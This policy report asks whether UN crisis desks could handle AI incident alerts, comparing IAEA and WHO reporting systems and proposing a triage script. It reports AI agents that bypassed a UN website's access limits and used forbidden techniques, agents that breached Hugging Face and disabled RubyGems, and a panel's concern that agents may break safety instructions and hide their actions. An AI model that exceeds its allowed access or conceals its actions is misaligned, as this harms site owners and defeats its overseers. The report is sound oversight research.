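WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and repeated the request the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January with a report of 44 cases. On 5 January WHO informed all governments through a restricted website for focal points and also published a notice for the public. The notice reported no evidence of significant transmission between people, based on the Chinese investigators' preliminary findings. China publicly confirmed such transmission on 20 January.

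The Regulations also provide for a formal alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern", which WHO's Director-General declares after consulting a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. It met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared the emergency that day.

WHO's first message to every government came five days after it found the Wuhan notice, and the formal alarm came after 30. The delay arose mainly because WHO had to wait for a reply from the only government with access to the patients, not because of the website or the contact list. WHO could report little about how the disease spread until that government told it more. A desk that received a tip about a runaway AI agent would depend on the developer in much the same way, but would have far less time to wait.

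### What changed in 2025

After two years of negotiation, governments agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025. They let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest level of alert. The conditions for declaring one include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems. The amendments also create a financial mechanism to help countries build the basic abilities the Regulations require, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

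Money for laboratories and disease surveillance may well help poorer countries report earlier. The new alert level will do less for early warning, because it is higher than the existing alarm and would come later in an outbreak. The amendments did not change the 24-hour limits.

How the amendments became binding is more relevant to AI. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them or enter reservations, and those that did neither were automatically bound (South Centre, 2025). An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it. But opting out is also easy. The United States and a few other countries formally rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, calls the rejections misguided. An AI reporting system with the same rule could gain members quickly and still lose the United States, where many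 of the leading developers are based.

### What the general-purpose desks are missing

Both specialist desks have five things that the UNOCC and OCHA have only in part, or only for other purposes.

| Feature | IAEA | WHO | UNOCC and OCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | States must report accidents that may affect another country | States must report qualifying events within 24 hours of assessing them | Peacekeeping missions must report to the UNOCC, but governments have no comparable duty to either office |
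| Shared scale or decision tool | INES, from 0 to 7 | The four questions of Annex 2 | A definition of crisis centred on the UN, and disaster colours based on the need for aid |
| Named counterparts | Official contact points available continuously | National focal points reachable at all times | Diplomats in New York and disaster managers |
| Experts on call | Specialists in reactors, radiation, security and external events | WHO's own disease specialists and a roster of outside experts | Environmental experts through OCHA, but none for AI |
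| Drills | ConvEx exercises | Regional exercises that test whether focal points respond | Exercises for relief teams, but no published drill for AI alerts |

The features depend on one another. Contact lists stay current because states must maintain them and drills soon reveal numbers that no longer work. Experts are more useful when reports arrive in a standard form, and a duty to report has little effect if officials can't tell which events it covers.

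Annex 2 is a better model for an AI decision tool than INES. Japan's provisional INES rating for Fukushima was 4 on 12 March, rose to 5 on 18 March and reached 7, the maximum, only on 12 April. INES helps explain an accident to the public, but a duty officer who waited for the final rating would have waited a month. The AI criteria from Gomez and colleagues follow Annex 2 in using questions that people may be able to answer early.

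### Late reports, and none at all

Neither system can force a government to be honest. Under the nuclear convention, disputes that the parties cannot settle within a year go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of this procedure. It is also too slow to help a neighbouring country that must decide the same night whether to keep children indoors.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported an accident that explained it. Scientists later traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The radiation was too weak to endanger people in the rest of Europe, so the silence did little harm there. The case showed that a state can stay silent about a release even after stations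 across Europe have detected it. Neighbouring countries could not detect the theft of an AI model this way, because it would release nothing into the air.

Reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that it is better to let another country report first, and AI developers may likewise prefer to let another developer do so.

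In both systems, governments make the official reports, but a company would often be the first to know about an AI incident. Companies also run nuclear plants, and the Convention covers accidents at their facilities, but it makes the state responsible for notifying other countries. This requires a national law that makes the operator inform its government, and a government office that passes the message on. At Fukushima, the operator took less than an hour to inform the government, which then took three hours to pass the message on.

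An AI developer would have no obvious way to use the nuclear alert system without going through its government. In 2011, only official contact points and relevant international organisations could use the IAEA's secure website. The agency passed other people's questions about Fukushima to its technical divisions or press office.

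## What happened when AI agents scanned a UN website in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, AI agents requested data from a UN statistics website more than 16,000 times, and worked around the site's limits when it refused them. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which runs the site, later said OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had told it about the activity. The case is a mild test of how news of an AI incident reaches the UN. By the time the story came out, the agents had stopped and had done no serious harm, so probably none of the messages about them counted as an AI alert, but those messages still had to reach someone at the UN who could use them.

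### Sixteen thousand requests for public figures

Anyone may read the data on the site, UNCTADstat. According to Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, the agents were looking for data such as the Productive Capacities Index, which compares how well equipped countries' economies are to produce goods and services. Rowan Howard-Jones, the independent engineer who reconstructed the episode, dated it from 13 April to 19 June. Over that period, 16,000 scans average about 235 a day, or one every six minutes, though the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站*, describes an intense burst in June.

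The site rejected 82 requests, roughly one in 200, because they came too fast. The agents kept going, bypassed the access limits and eventually used techniques that the site's operator had expressly forbidden. Their original task seems to have been an ordinary search for public information.

People described the same behaviour very differently. Howard-Jones stopped short of calling it hacking. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford University, said it almost counted as hacking, but also called it very aggressive data collection. An OpenAI spokeswoman said most of the activity the company had reviewed so far involved routine research. UNCTAD blamed a "rogue AI model". A duty officer might have received any of these descriptions, and each would have suggested a different event.

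UNCTAD also said that the agents had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service, as Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports. UNCTAD has an interest in saying this about its own website, but the claim is easy to believe because the agents were looking for figures that UNCTAD publishes for free.

### Fourteen weeks of quiet

The UNCTAD story broke in the same week that world leaders met at the UN in New York, during a bad two weeks for OpenAI.

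| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 April | The scanning of UNCTADstat begins |
| 19 June | The scanning ends |
| Summer | Agents under evaluation at OpenAI breach the systems of another company, Hugging Face |
| By 17 September | OpenAI acknowledges six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes its brief on the Hugging Face breach |
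| 23 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speaks to the UN Security Council |
| 25 September | OpenAI confirms that its agents behaved badly on several US government websites |
| Before 26 September, exact date unclear | Howard-Jones tells UNCTAD's security team about a weakness in the site |
| 26 September | Howard-Jones publishes the findings |
| By 27 September, exact date unclear | OpenAI contacts the UN |
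| By 28 September | UNCTAD discloses the case and calls for mandatory reporting |

Howard-Jones's report came almost 24 weeks after the first scan and 14 weeks after the last. By comparison, WHO's delay over the Wuhan outbreak was five days. The comparison is a little unfair to UNCTAD, because its staff may not have known for most of that time that there was anything to report.

The site's administrators would have had difficulty noticing the scan, because researchers and businesses routinely use programs to download tables from public statistics sites. An administrator who saw 82 refusals in ten weeks would have had no reason to call the UNOCC, and the call would have puzzled the watch officer.

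UNCTAD's own records would probably not have led its staff to OpenAI either, because important evidence was in the editing history of a German wiki, which they would have had little reason to check. Howard-Jones worked from data gathered by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and found that the agents had built pages with labels that seemed to refer to ChatGPT and OpenAI. Anyone can type a label, so this was weak evidence on its own. Howard-Jones also traced UNCTAD-related activity on a small public wiki to 54 addresses on Microsoft's cloud service. Of these, 45 had also edited the German wiki, which had long been dormant and where OpenAI's agents had been coordinating with one another. Howard-Jones concluded that OpenAI had very probably run the agents.

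OpenAI was in a much better position, because a developer can keep records of what its agents do during training and evaluation. It is unclear when anyone at the company first connected those records with UNCTAD. If staff knew in June, the company waited three months to say so. If they found out in September, OpenAI had been running agents without knowing what they did to other people's websites. That is arguably worse for an alert system that relies on developers to report incidents.

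### Who told the UN first?

Two outsiders contacted the UN. According to Riley, Howard-Jones told UNCTAD's security team about one of the weaknesses before publishing. OpenAI and UNCTAD have both said that OpenAI also made contact. It is unclear which contact came first.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company was "reviewing these findings", meaning Howard-Jones's, and had contacted the UN to offer a briefing. This suggests that OpenAI was reacting to the researcher's work, in which case Howard-Jones probably reached UNCTAD first. But OpenAI was already broadly reviewing how its models had misbehaved, and its staff could have found the scans themselves and told UNCTAD some days earlier.

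The two messages may also have contained different information. Howard-Jones might have reported a vulnerability in the website without naming a culprit, as security researchers usually do. UNCTAD would then have learned about the vulnerability from Howard-Jones and about OpenAI's involvement from OpenAI. Both would matter in an emergency, because the victim needs to know what to repair and whom to call to stop the attack.

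### Which office heard the news?

Howard-Jones's message went to UNCTAD's security staff. OpenAI's spokeswoman mentioned only "the U.N.", which could mean UNCTAD, the Secretary-General's office or a diplomat someone at the company knew. It is unclear whether anyone then told the UNOCC, or the UN's cyber responders at OICT and UNICC. They may have heard within the hour without outsiders knowing.

The news did reach senior officials. By 28 September, Under-Secretary-General Melissa Fleming had said that the UN "is also the victim of a rogue AI model", according to Arete News. A crisis desk could have briefed her, but so could UNCTAD's managers or a press officer. The Wall Street Journal had asked the UN for comment by 27 September, and that request could also have alerted senior officials.

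The timing shows only a little about how the UN responds out of hours. Howard-Jones published on a Saturday. The UN did not immediately answer the Journal, and UNCTAD's account was public by Monday. It is normal for a press office to take a weekend to agree on a statement about an attack that ended in June, and that delay does not show how quickly a duty officer would have acted if the scanning had still been going on.

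Howard-Jones could also have used the UN's responsible disclosure policy. It is unclear whether the message to UNCTAD went that way or straight to an address the researcher had found. Under the policy's 90-day confidentiality rule, a researcher who reported a weakness in September would normally have had to wait until December to publish it. But according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's agents may still have been active in September.

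### One victim among many

Nolan reported on 24 September that researchers had found undisclosed attacks on Australian government websites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. The Australian government said that week that OpenAI's agents had broken into one of its websites, and officials began investigating. The next day OpenAI confirmed misbehaviour on several US government sites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Rochefort (2026) reported in *Ça n'en finit plus* that, a week earlier, the company had acknowledged six other cases from the previous six months and announced a framework for disclosing such cases more systematically.

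Each of these victims could reasonably have treated its own case as a nuisance, but together the cases look more like a fault in how OpenAI trained or supervised its agents, which would interest any government with a website. Outside researchers with no official role did much of the work of comparing the cases. An international desk could make these comparisons if victims and developers sent it small incidents as well as large ones.

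The flowchart from Gomez and colleagues has a step for grouping related incidents, but its longest time window is 90 days. An assessor who counted back 90 days from the date of Howard-Jones's report would have reached only 28 June, nine days after the scanning of UNCTADstat stopped. The windows suit incidents that people report soon after they happen. To cover agents that nobody notices for months, the windows would have to be longer or run from the date of discovery.

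### The breach of Hugging Face

Howard-Jones's report came five days after the UN published an assessment of a more serious incident. During the summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The assessment was the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in August 2025.

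*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, an announcement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), lists three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said all three had occurred together in a real system. Previously, researchers had only warned that this could happen.

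The panel offers two explanations. In the first, which it calls the default interpretation, people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards failed to keep up with what the agents could do. That would be a bad but familiar problem, which organisations know roughly how to fix. In the second, current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Both explanations could be true, since an agent with a bad goal still needs a security weakness to exploit. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI agents will stay controllable.

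Concealment should worry anyone designing an alert system, because if agents learn to hide their actions from the developer, the first warning may have to come from a victim or an independent researcher like Howard-Jones.

The agents that scanned UNCTADstat fit the panel's first explanation more easily. Somebody apparently gave them a legitimate task, and they pursued it with too much determination. It is also unclear whether this was a loss of control, which the panel defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI might have been able to stop the agents in a minute if anyone had asked it to.

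### Two routes into the UN

The two incidents reached the UN in different ways. The UN body that was scanned learned of it from a researcher's message and a company's notification. The Hugging Face breach involved two companies, and the panel's experts studied it and then explained it to every government at once. The panel's announcement does not cover how the companies found out about the breach, or whether either told a public authority at the time.

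The panel cannot replace a crisis desk. If the breach had happened by the end of August, the brief appeared at least three weeks later, and even then it was released as an "advance unedited version" to be ready for the leaders' meeting. That is fast for 40 scientists who have to agree on a text, but much too slow to help a company whose systems are under attack, which was never the panel's job.

UNCTAD's security team could have received an urgent message, but its members had no particular reason to know what an AI agent's behaviour implied for anyone else. The panel had that expertise but no duty to respond to urgent messages. There seems to be no published procedure for passing a warning between them, or from either of them to the UNOCC. The panel says that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

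### UNCTAD's call for mandatory reporting

After disclosing the case, UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting. Altman had made a similar request to the Security Council on 23 September, asking for accurate and timely incident reports and common rules for classifying them. According to 澎湃新闻, he also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly discovered threats. It is not clear that a UN agency running a statistics website, as UNCTAD does, would belong to any of those groups.

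The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but experience with it is not very encouraging. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents knocked out RubyGems, a service that programmers use to share code. OpenAI filed no formal incident report, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, though the EU's AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It is not entirely clear how severe an incident has to be before the Act requires a report.

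The UNCTADstat scan almost certainly would not count as a serious incident, since even an attack that took a service offline might not. UNCTAD says the site kept running and no confidential information was lost, so a developer could decide in good faith that a rule about serious incidents did not apply. A rule would need a much lower threshold to cover this case, which prompted UNCTAD's appeal. That threshold would also produce a great many reports of minor misbehaviour by agents on websites, and a desk that received them all would need people to sort them.

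A narrower duty might work better. Developers who found that their agents had deliberately bypassed a system's access limits could be required to tell its owner within a few days, and to send a public authority only a periodic list of such cases. UNCTAD would then have been notified without anyone having to decide whether the scanning was serious, and an analyst could look for patterns across several developers' lists. Serious incidents would still need an immediate call. This duty would not have helped in April if OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, but it would give the company a reason to check.

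### If the agents had been destructive

A destructive attack would probably have become known much sooner, because victims notice when their systems stop working. If agents had done to a UN relief agency what they did to RubyGems, staff would have complained within minutes, and UNICC's analysts might have been working on the problem before the complaints arrived. The long silence over UNCTADstat is therefore a poor guide to how the UN would learn of a destructive attack, though it is a better guide to incidents that leave the victim's systems working, such as the theft of a model's weights.

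Even in an obvious emergency, the UN's staff would need to reach the developer. They could block the agents' addresses and restore damaged files, but if the agents kept finding new ways in, only the people running them could switch them off. The contact OpenAI described in September was an offer of a briefing, which suited an episode that had ended three months earlier. It is unclear whether a UN officer could have reached the right engineer at 03:00 in May. The UN could easily test this kind of access by asking OpenAI for an emergency number and calling it one Saturday night.

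## Can generalist duty officers judge an AI incident?

The duty officers who answer the phone at night in the UN's watch rooms are mostly generalists. An emergency number for OpenAI would be of little use to them if they did not know what to ask the engineer who picked up.

### Who is on shift

Candidates for the UNOCC's 2026 watch-room post need a master's degree in political science, history, international relations, journalism or a related field, or a first degree and two additional years of experience. They also need at least two years of relevant work and direct experience of crisis support. Whoever is hired could well have to take the call if a developer reports a stolen AI model outside office hours.

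For a more senior post in the same room, the United Nations' *Political Affairs Officer* (2025) lists the same degrees but also requires a year in an operations room and a year of data analytics and digital mapping. An older UN notice, also titled *Political Affairs Officer*, listed both kinds of experience as only "desirable". The centre may now be looking for staff with more technical experience, though two notices are weak evidence.

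The most technical post is the United Nations' *Programme Management Officer* (2025), which requires two years with data tools such as Power BI and experience of Unite Aware, the software that peacekeeping missions use for situational awareness. But the post is in the Information Management Unit, not the watch room, and its holder mainly helps missions adopt Unite Aware. Being able to chart attacks on convoys would not help someone judge whether an AI agent could copy itself to another data centre.

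None of the four notices requires any knowledge of AI or cybersecurity. The notices set only minimum requirements, so some officers may know more. But callers can't choose who is on duty, so they can only count on what the least expert officer on the rota knows.

### What generalists do well

Relaying an alert requires working quickly and accurately and keeping a good contact list, and watch officers have practice in all three. According to the older United Nations notice, they keep a confidential database of contacts for the UN's leaders and affiliated organisations, and connect calls on request. Sierra Leone ran a much larger relay during its Ebola epidemic, through a free national call centre that opened in August 2014. Dispatchers there took reports of possible cases and phoned response teams in the districts (Miller, Sukalac and colleagues, 2015, *Use of a Nationwide Call Center for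 Ebola Response and Monitoring*). The teams included surveillance officers, so the dispatchers did not have to work out who had Ebola.

Generalists can also do some triage with a script. England's urgent medical line, NHS 111, handles more than 50,000 calls a day, and staff without medical training answer most of them, using questions supplied by software. The questions continue until the call handler can't safely rule out a particular condition, and that determines what kind of care the caller needs and how soon. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that the software is not meant to diagnose anyone. Clinicians can advise the call handler or take over the call.

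In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works using 98,946 calls from north-west England. A call handler had rated each call first, and a clinician, usually a nurse, had then rated it again. The researchers checked both ratings against hospital records for the next 24 hours.

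| What the researchers measured | Call handlers with a script | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Of patients who went to an emergency department, share rated as needing care within 6 hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Of patients who did not go, share rated as able to wait more than an hour | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Of patients rated as needing care within 2 hours, share who went | 21% | 46% |
| Of patients whom hospital staff put in the two most urgent categories, share rated as needing care within an hour | 52.5% | 23.2% |

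The call handlers missed fewer of the sickest patients but raised a great many false alarms. Sexton and colleagues conclude that the NHS should not use call handlers alone, because they would create too much avoidable work for emergency services. The comparison is probably biased in favour of the clinicians, since patients heard the clinician's advice last and many would have followed it.

Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, found the same caution in 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber. When a clinically trained adviser was involved, 31 per cent of callers were told to care for the child at home, compared with 0.9 per cent when call handlers worked alone. The calls were not randomly assigned, and the clinical advisers were free to depart from the script, so medical knowledge may not explain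 the whole gap. Still, it suggests that a crisis desk would need experts largely so that it could say with confidence when an alert needs no immediate action.

### When to wake the expert

Access to an expert does not necessarily improve decisions. Swedish emergency dispatchers get 14 weeks' training and can bring a nurse into a call. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) compared 23,723 calls that dispatchers handled alone with 1,302 in which a nurse helped. Dispatchers working alone chose the same priority as the ambulance crew later did in 51 per cent of calls, against 42 per cent with a nurse. They gave top priority to 55 per cent of the most urgent patients, against 30 per cent with a nurse.

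These results do not show that the nurses made things worse, because dispatchers may have asked for help with the most confusing calls and the researchers did not know what symptoms the callers had reported. The service had no rules on when to ask for a nurse, so each dispatcher decided alone. Before it opens, an AI desk should have written rules on when duty officers ask for expert help.

The script also affects accuracy. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, 53 Swedish call-takers handled simulated calls using two protocols. They recognised 83 per cent of top-priority cases with one and 54 per cent with the other, but they also overrated more calls with the first (38 per cent against 29). Whoever writes a script for AI alerts should therefore test it with actors first. Results vary widely even for a familiar illness. *The accuracy of medical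 dispatch*, a systematic review, covers studies in which dispatchers recognised between 53 and 86 per cent of strokes.

### Why AI alerts are harder than chest pain

An AI desk would have little experience to draw on, whereas doctors have seen millions of patients with chest pain. It would also have more reason than an ambulance service to suspect its callers, because some might be trying to damage a competitor.

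Some alerts would be ambiguous even if everyone were honest. For example, California's frontier AI law counts a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls as a critical incident, according to the National Law Review. A duty officer could record such a report, but could not tell whether the model had deceived its developer or made a mistake. Other alerts might be forged, or come from an investor who had bet against the developer's shares, and a chatbot can supply the technical detail for them in seconds.

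The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, already have this problem. The program has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The project used to pay people who found security flaws in the program. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine and that about 20 per cent were AI-generated junk. He added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, people admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped. The project ended payments for reports in January 2026.

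The reports have since become much better, but handling them has not become easier. Stenberg, quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), described receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, and said they were typically long and detailed. Detailed reports can still be wrong. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that an AI tool produced 45 findings about curl, of which the team confirmed only five as vulnerabilities. One of the others had the problem backwards, and its recommended fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. A political scientist on night duty would almost certainly have missed that error.

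Fixed warning signs are of limited help to people who have had little practice applying them. In 2015 Sierra Leone had 7,416 community monitors, briefly trained to report six signs of Ebola, such as two or more sick or dead people in one household. They could also report anything else that worried them as "other". Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015*, counted 12,126 alerts in seven months, 95 per cent of them filed under "other". Supervisors and local health officers passed on 93 per cent of all alerts. Only 16 alerts turned out to be Ebola, out of 53 confirmed cases in those districts.

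Even so, the monitors found a few cases with no known link to other patients, within three days of the first symptoms. They also found three measles outbreaks, which nobody had asked them to look for. An AI script should include an "other" option too, provided that someone with technical knowledge reads the entries.

### Ten questions for the duty officer

California's general emergency office, Cal OES, takes incident reports under SB 53 from developers and the public through a secure portal, which it advertises on the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. That may be enough for a report that can arrive 15 days later, but a duty officer has to know what to do in the next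 hour. The draft below is for that officer, and nobody has tested it.

| | Question | What the duty officer does with the answer | Expert needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who are you, and how can we call you back? | Calls back on a number from the desk's own list or the organisation's public one | Only if the caller is an unknown researcher |
| 2 | Which AI system is it, who made it and who is running it? | Writes down names and versions, and accepts "don't know" | No |
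| 3 | What has it done, in your own words? | Records the answer without tidying it up | Yes, to judge whether it is plausible |
| 4 | When did it start, and when did you notice? | Notes both times, with the time zone | No |
| 5 | Is it still going on or spreading? | Treats "don't know" as yes | Yes, to check a "no" |
| 6 | Who can shut it off, and have they tried? | Gets a name and number, and rings | Yes, to judge whether a shutdown has worked |
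| 7 | Who has been harmed, or soon could be, and in which countries? | Picks recipients from the contact list | Only for harm that has not happened yet |
| 8 | What evidence do you have? | Asks the caller to keep it, and does not open any files | Yes |
| 9 | Who else have you told? | Rings one of them | No |
| 10 | What may we pass on, and to whom? | Reads the answer back to the caller | No |

The script includes no questions about motives because a dishonest caller will give the convenient answer, as Stenberg discovered. Questions 1, 6 and 9 are more useful because the answers give the officer someone else to call.

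The officer should wake the expert if the answers suggest any of the immediate triggers in the flowchart from Gomez and colleagues, if the harm may still be spreading, or if this is the second call about the same system. The last condition is a lesson from NHS 111's COVID-19 calls. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) found that, among callers who later became critically ill or died, those who had rung three or more times had about four times the odds of having been wrongly rated as non-urgent.

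These rules would sometimes wake an expert over a minor incident. If an administrator had called about the scanning of UNCTADstat in May 2026, the officer would have learned that an unknown system was still active and that nobody knew who could stop it. The officer would then have had to wake an expert, although the program was only downloading free economic statistics. Such calls are tolerable if the expert can resolve them in ten minutes and they don't come every night. The IAEA accepts a similar burden by keeping specialists on call. The UN's scientific panel on AI could suggest names for an equivalent roster.

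### How many false alarms?

Suppose a desk receives 200 messages a year, of which 4 are genuine AI alerts. These figures are invented, as are the error rates. The officers pass on 90 per cent of the genuine alerts, or 3.6 a year on average. They also wrongly pass on 10 per cent of the other 196 messages, which makes 19.6 false alerts. The share of alerts that are genuine is then:

3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 19.6) = 16%

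The table shows what happens to that share when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Invented case | Genuine alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers wrongly pass on 10% of the other messages | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16% |
| They wrongly pass on 1% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| They wrongly pass on 10% but catch every genuine alert | 4.0 | 19.6 | 17% |
| They wrongly pass on 1%, but the desk gets 2,000 messages | 3.6 | 20.0 | 15% |

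With a 10 per cent error rate, about five in six of the desk's alerts are false alarms. An official woken by a few of them would start leaving the phone until morning, and would eventually miss a real emergency. With a 1 per cent error rate, nearly two in three alerts are real, and most officials would get up to respond. The desk catches no more real emergencies than before, but officials are far more likely to act on its alerts.

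Catching every genuine alert would hardly change the share, because there are so few, but a flood of messages would change it a great deal. If AI tools made it easier to write to the desk, as they have for curl, and messages rose tenfold, there would again be about 20 false alerts a year, even with the lower error rate.

The simplest way to get from 10 per cent to 1 per cent is to have an expert review the messages officers want to pass on. In the first case, there would be about 23 a year, or one every 16 days, which is a light load for a roster. If the expert dismissed nine in ten of the false alerts, two a year would remain, but the expert would also occasionally dismiss a genuine one.

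Even the 10 per cent may be optimistic. Marincowitz and colleagues followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 with suspected COVID-19. Within 30 days, 3 per cent had died or needed organ support. The service had rated 74 per cent of these seriously ill patients as urgent, but only 5.6 per cent of all the callers it rated urgent became that ill. At the same error rates, the invented desk would pass on 3 genuine alerts a year and about 75 false ones. The comparison is harsh on NHS 111, since many patients who recovered had good reason to see a doctor quickly. But its staff also had a professionally written script and thousands of calls to practise on.

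### What to leave to the expert

Without help, generalists can receive an alert, call back a known sender, relay the message word for word, chase acknowledgements and send updates. With a script, they can also collect the facts, choose recipients when harm has already occurred, and decide when to wake the expert. If the expert does not answer within, say, 15 minutes, the officer should mark the message as unverified and relay it to a short list of technical contacts.

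The expert is needed to judge whether a technical claim is plausible, to dismiss a credible-sounding warning and to close an alert. Closing an alert may be the most dangerous of these, because governments given a mistaken all-clear may reconnect their systems while the agent is still running. Experts also make mistakes at night. In the English study, Sexton and colleagues found that among patients who later went into hospital, the odds of an underestimate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician assessed them between midnight and 6am as in the afternoon. An all-clear at 04:00 should therefore wait until morning unless a second expert agrees to it.

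## Do these units have the authority and trust to take AI reports?

Governments, companies and researchers may report a dangerous AI system to the UN Secretariat at any hour, though none of them has a duty to. The duty officer may take and record the report without anyone's permission, but it is less clear whether the officer may then tell other governments.

| Question | UNOCC | OCHA |
|---|---|---|
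| May it receive an AI alert? | Yes | Yes |
| May it pass the alert to governments? | Probably, on the Secretary-General's authority, though no published rule covers it | Yes, if the incident could become a humanitarian emergency |
| Must anyone report to it? | Only parts of the UN itself | No |

### What the Charter allows

The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer and can reorganise the Secretariat within the budget the General Assembly approves. He could probably tell the UNOCC to accept AI alerts without a vote, though new posts would need one. Willmot advises against seeking governments' approval for improvements the Secretary-General can make alone, because asking reopens old arguments.

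Article 98 of the Charter allows the General Assembly, the Security Council and the UN's other main bodies to give the Secretary-General further functions. None of them appears to have asked for an AI alert desk. A short General Assembly resolution would remove any doubt about whether the UNOCC may pass alerts to governments. The duty officer could also cite it if a ministry questioned a call in the middle of the night.

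Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that, in the Secretary-General's opinion, "may threaten" peace, so the theft of a dangerous AI model could qualify before anyone had used it. But a watch officer cannot invoke the article, and invoking it notifies only the Council's 15 members. Secretaries-General have also rarely used it. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the resolution that followed. Article 99 is more useful as a justification for the crisis desks to take AI reports, since the Secretary-General has to hear about threats in order to raise them.

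The Council might not know how to respond to an AI alert anyway. According to *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI. Its members have also done little to work out when an AI incident would be a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, a finding that would allow the Council to use its strongest powers.

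### Could the UN make reporting compulsory?

Treaties require states to report certain nuclear and health events, but no worldwide treaty requires them to report AI events. The Security Council could create such a duty without a treaty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which requires all states to take steps against terrorism, including giving one another early warning. A similar resolution on AI would bind every member state immediately.

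A Security Council resolution requiring AI reports would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. That looks unlikely, since the Center on International Cooperation judges that these permanent members do not agree enough even to create a subsidiary body or agenda item for AI and conflict. Like the nuclear convention, the resolution would also need national reporting laws to support it. For now, a UN desk would depend on voluntary reports.

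### OCHA may warn without asking permission

OCHA's authority comes from General Assembly resolution 46/182, which governments adopted in December 1991. The resolution created the post of Emergency Relief Coordinator, and the department set up to support that post became OCHA in 1998. The coordinator processes requests from affected countries and pools early-warning information about emergencies. The United Nations' *Crisis and Emergency Response* page attributes worsening humanitarian crises to conflict and climate change, but the resolution is not limited to those causes.

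The resolution requires the affected country to consent to aid and, in principle, to appeal for it first. These requirements don't apply to sharing information. OCHA would need Kenya's agreement to send a disaster team to Nairobi, but it could warn Kenya without asking permission that an AI agent was attacking hospitals in the region.

Another passage would be more awkward for AI alerts, because it provides that early-warning information should go to all interested governments, promptly and without restriction. That rule suits cyclones and famines, but an OCHA officer who had promised to keep the details of a cyberattack confidential would have trouble following it. Sending those details to every government would also probably help some attackers.

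### The Emergency Platform that governments did not accept

In 2021 Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to get clearer authority for large crises. Under the proposal, detailed in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), the General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts when a "complex global shock" struck. The platform would be a set of protocols, with no permanent staff or building. The proposal's list of possible shocks includes large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace, accidents or attacks with biological agents, and unforeseen "black swan" events. The list does not mention AI, but those three would cover much of what people fear from it.

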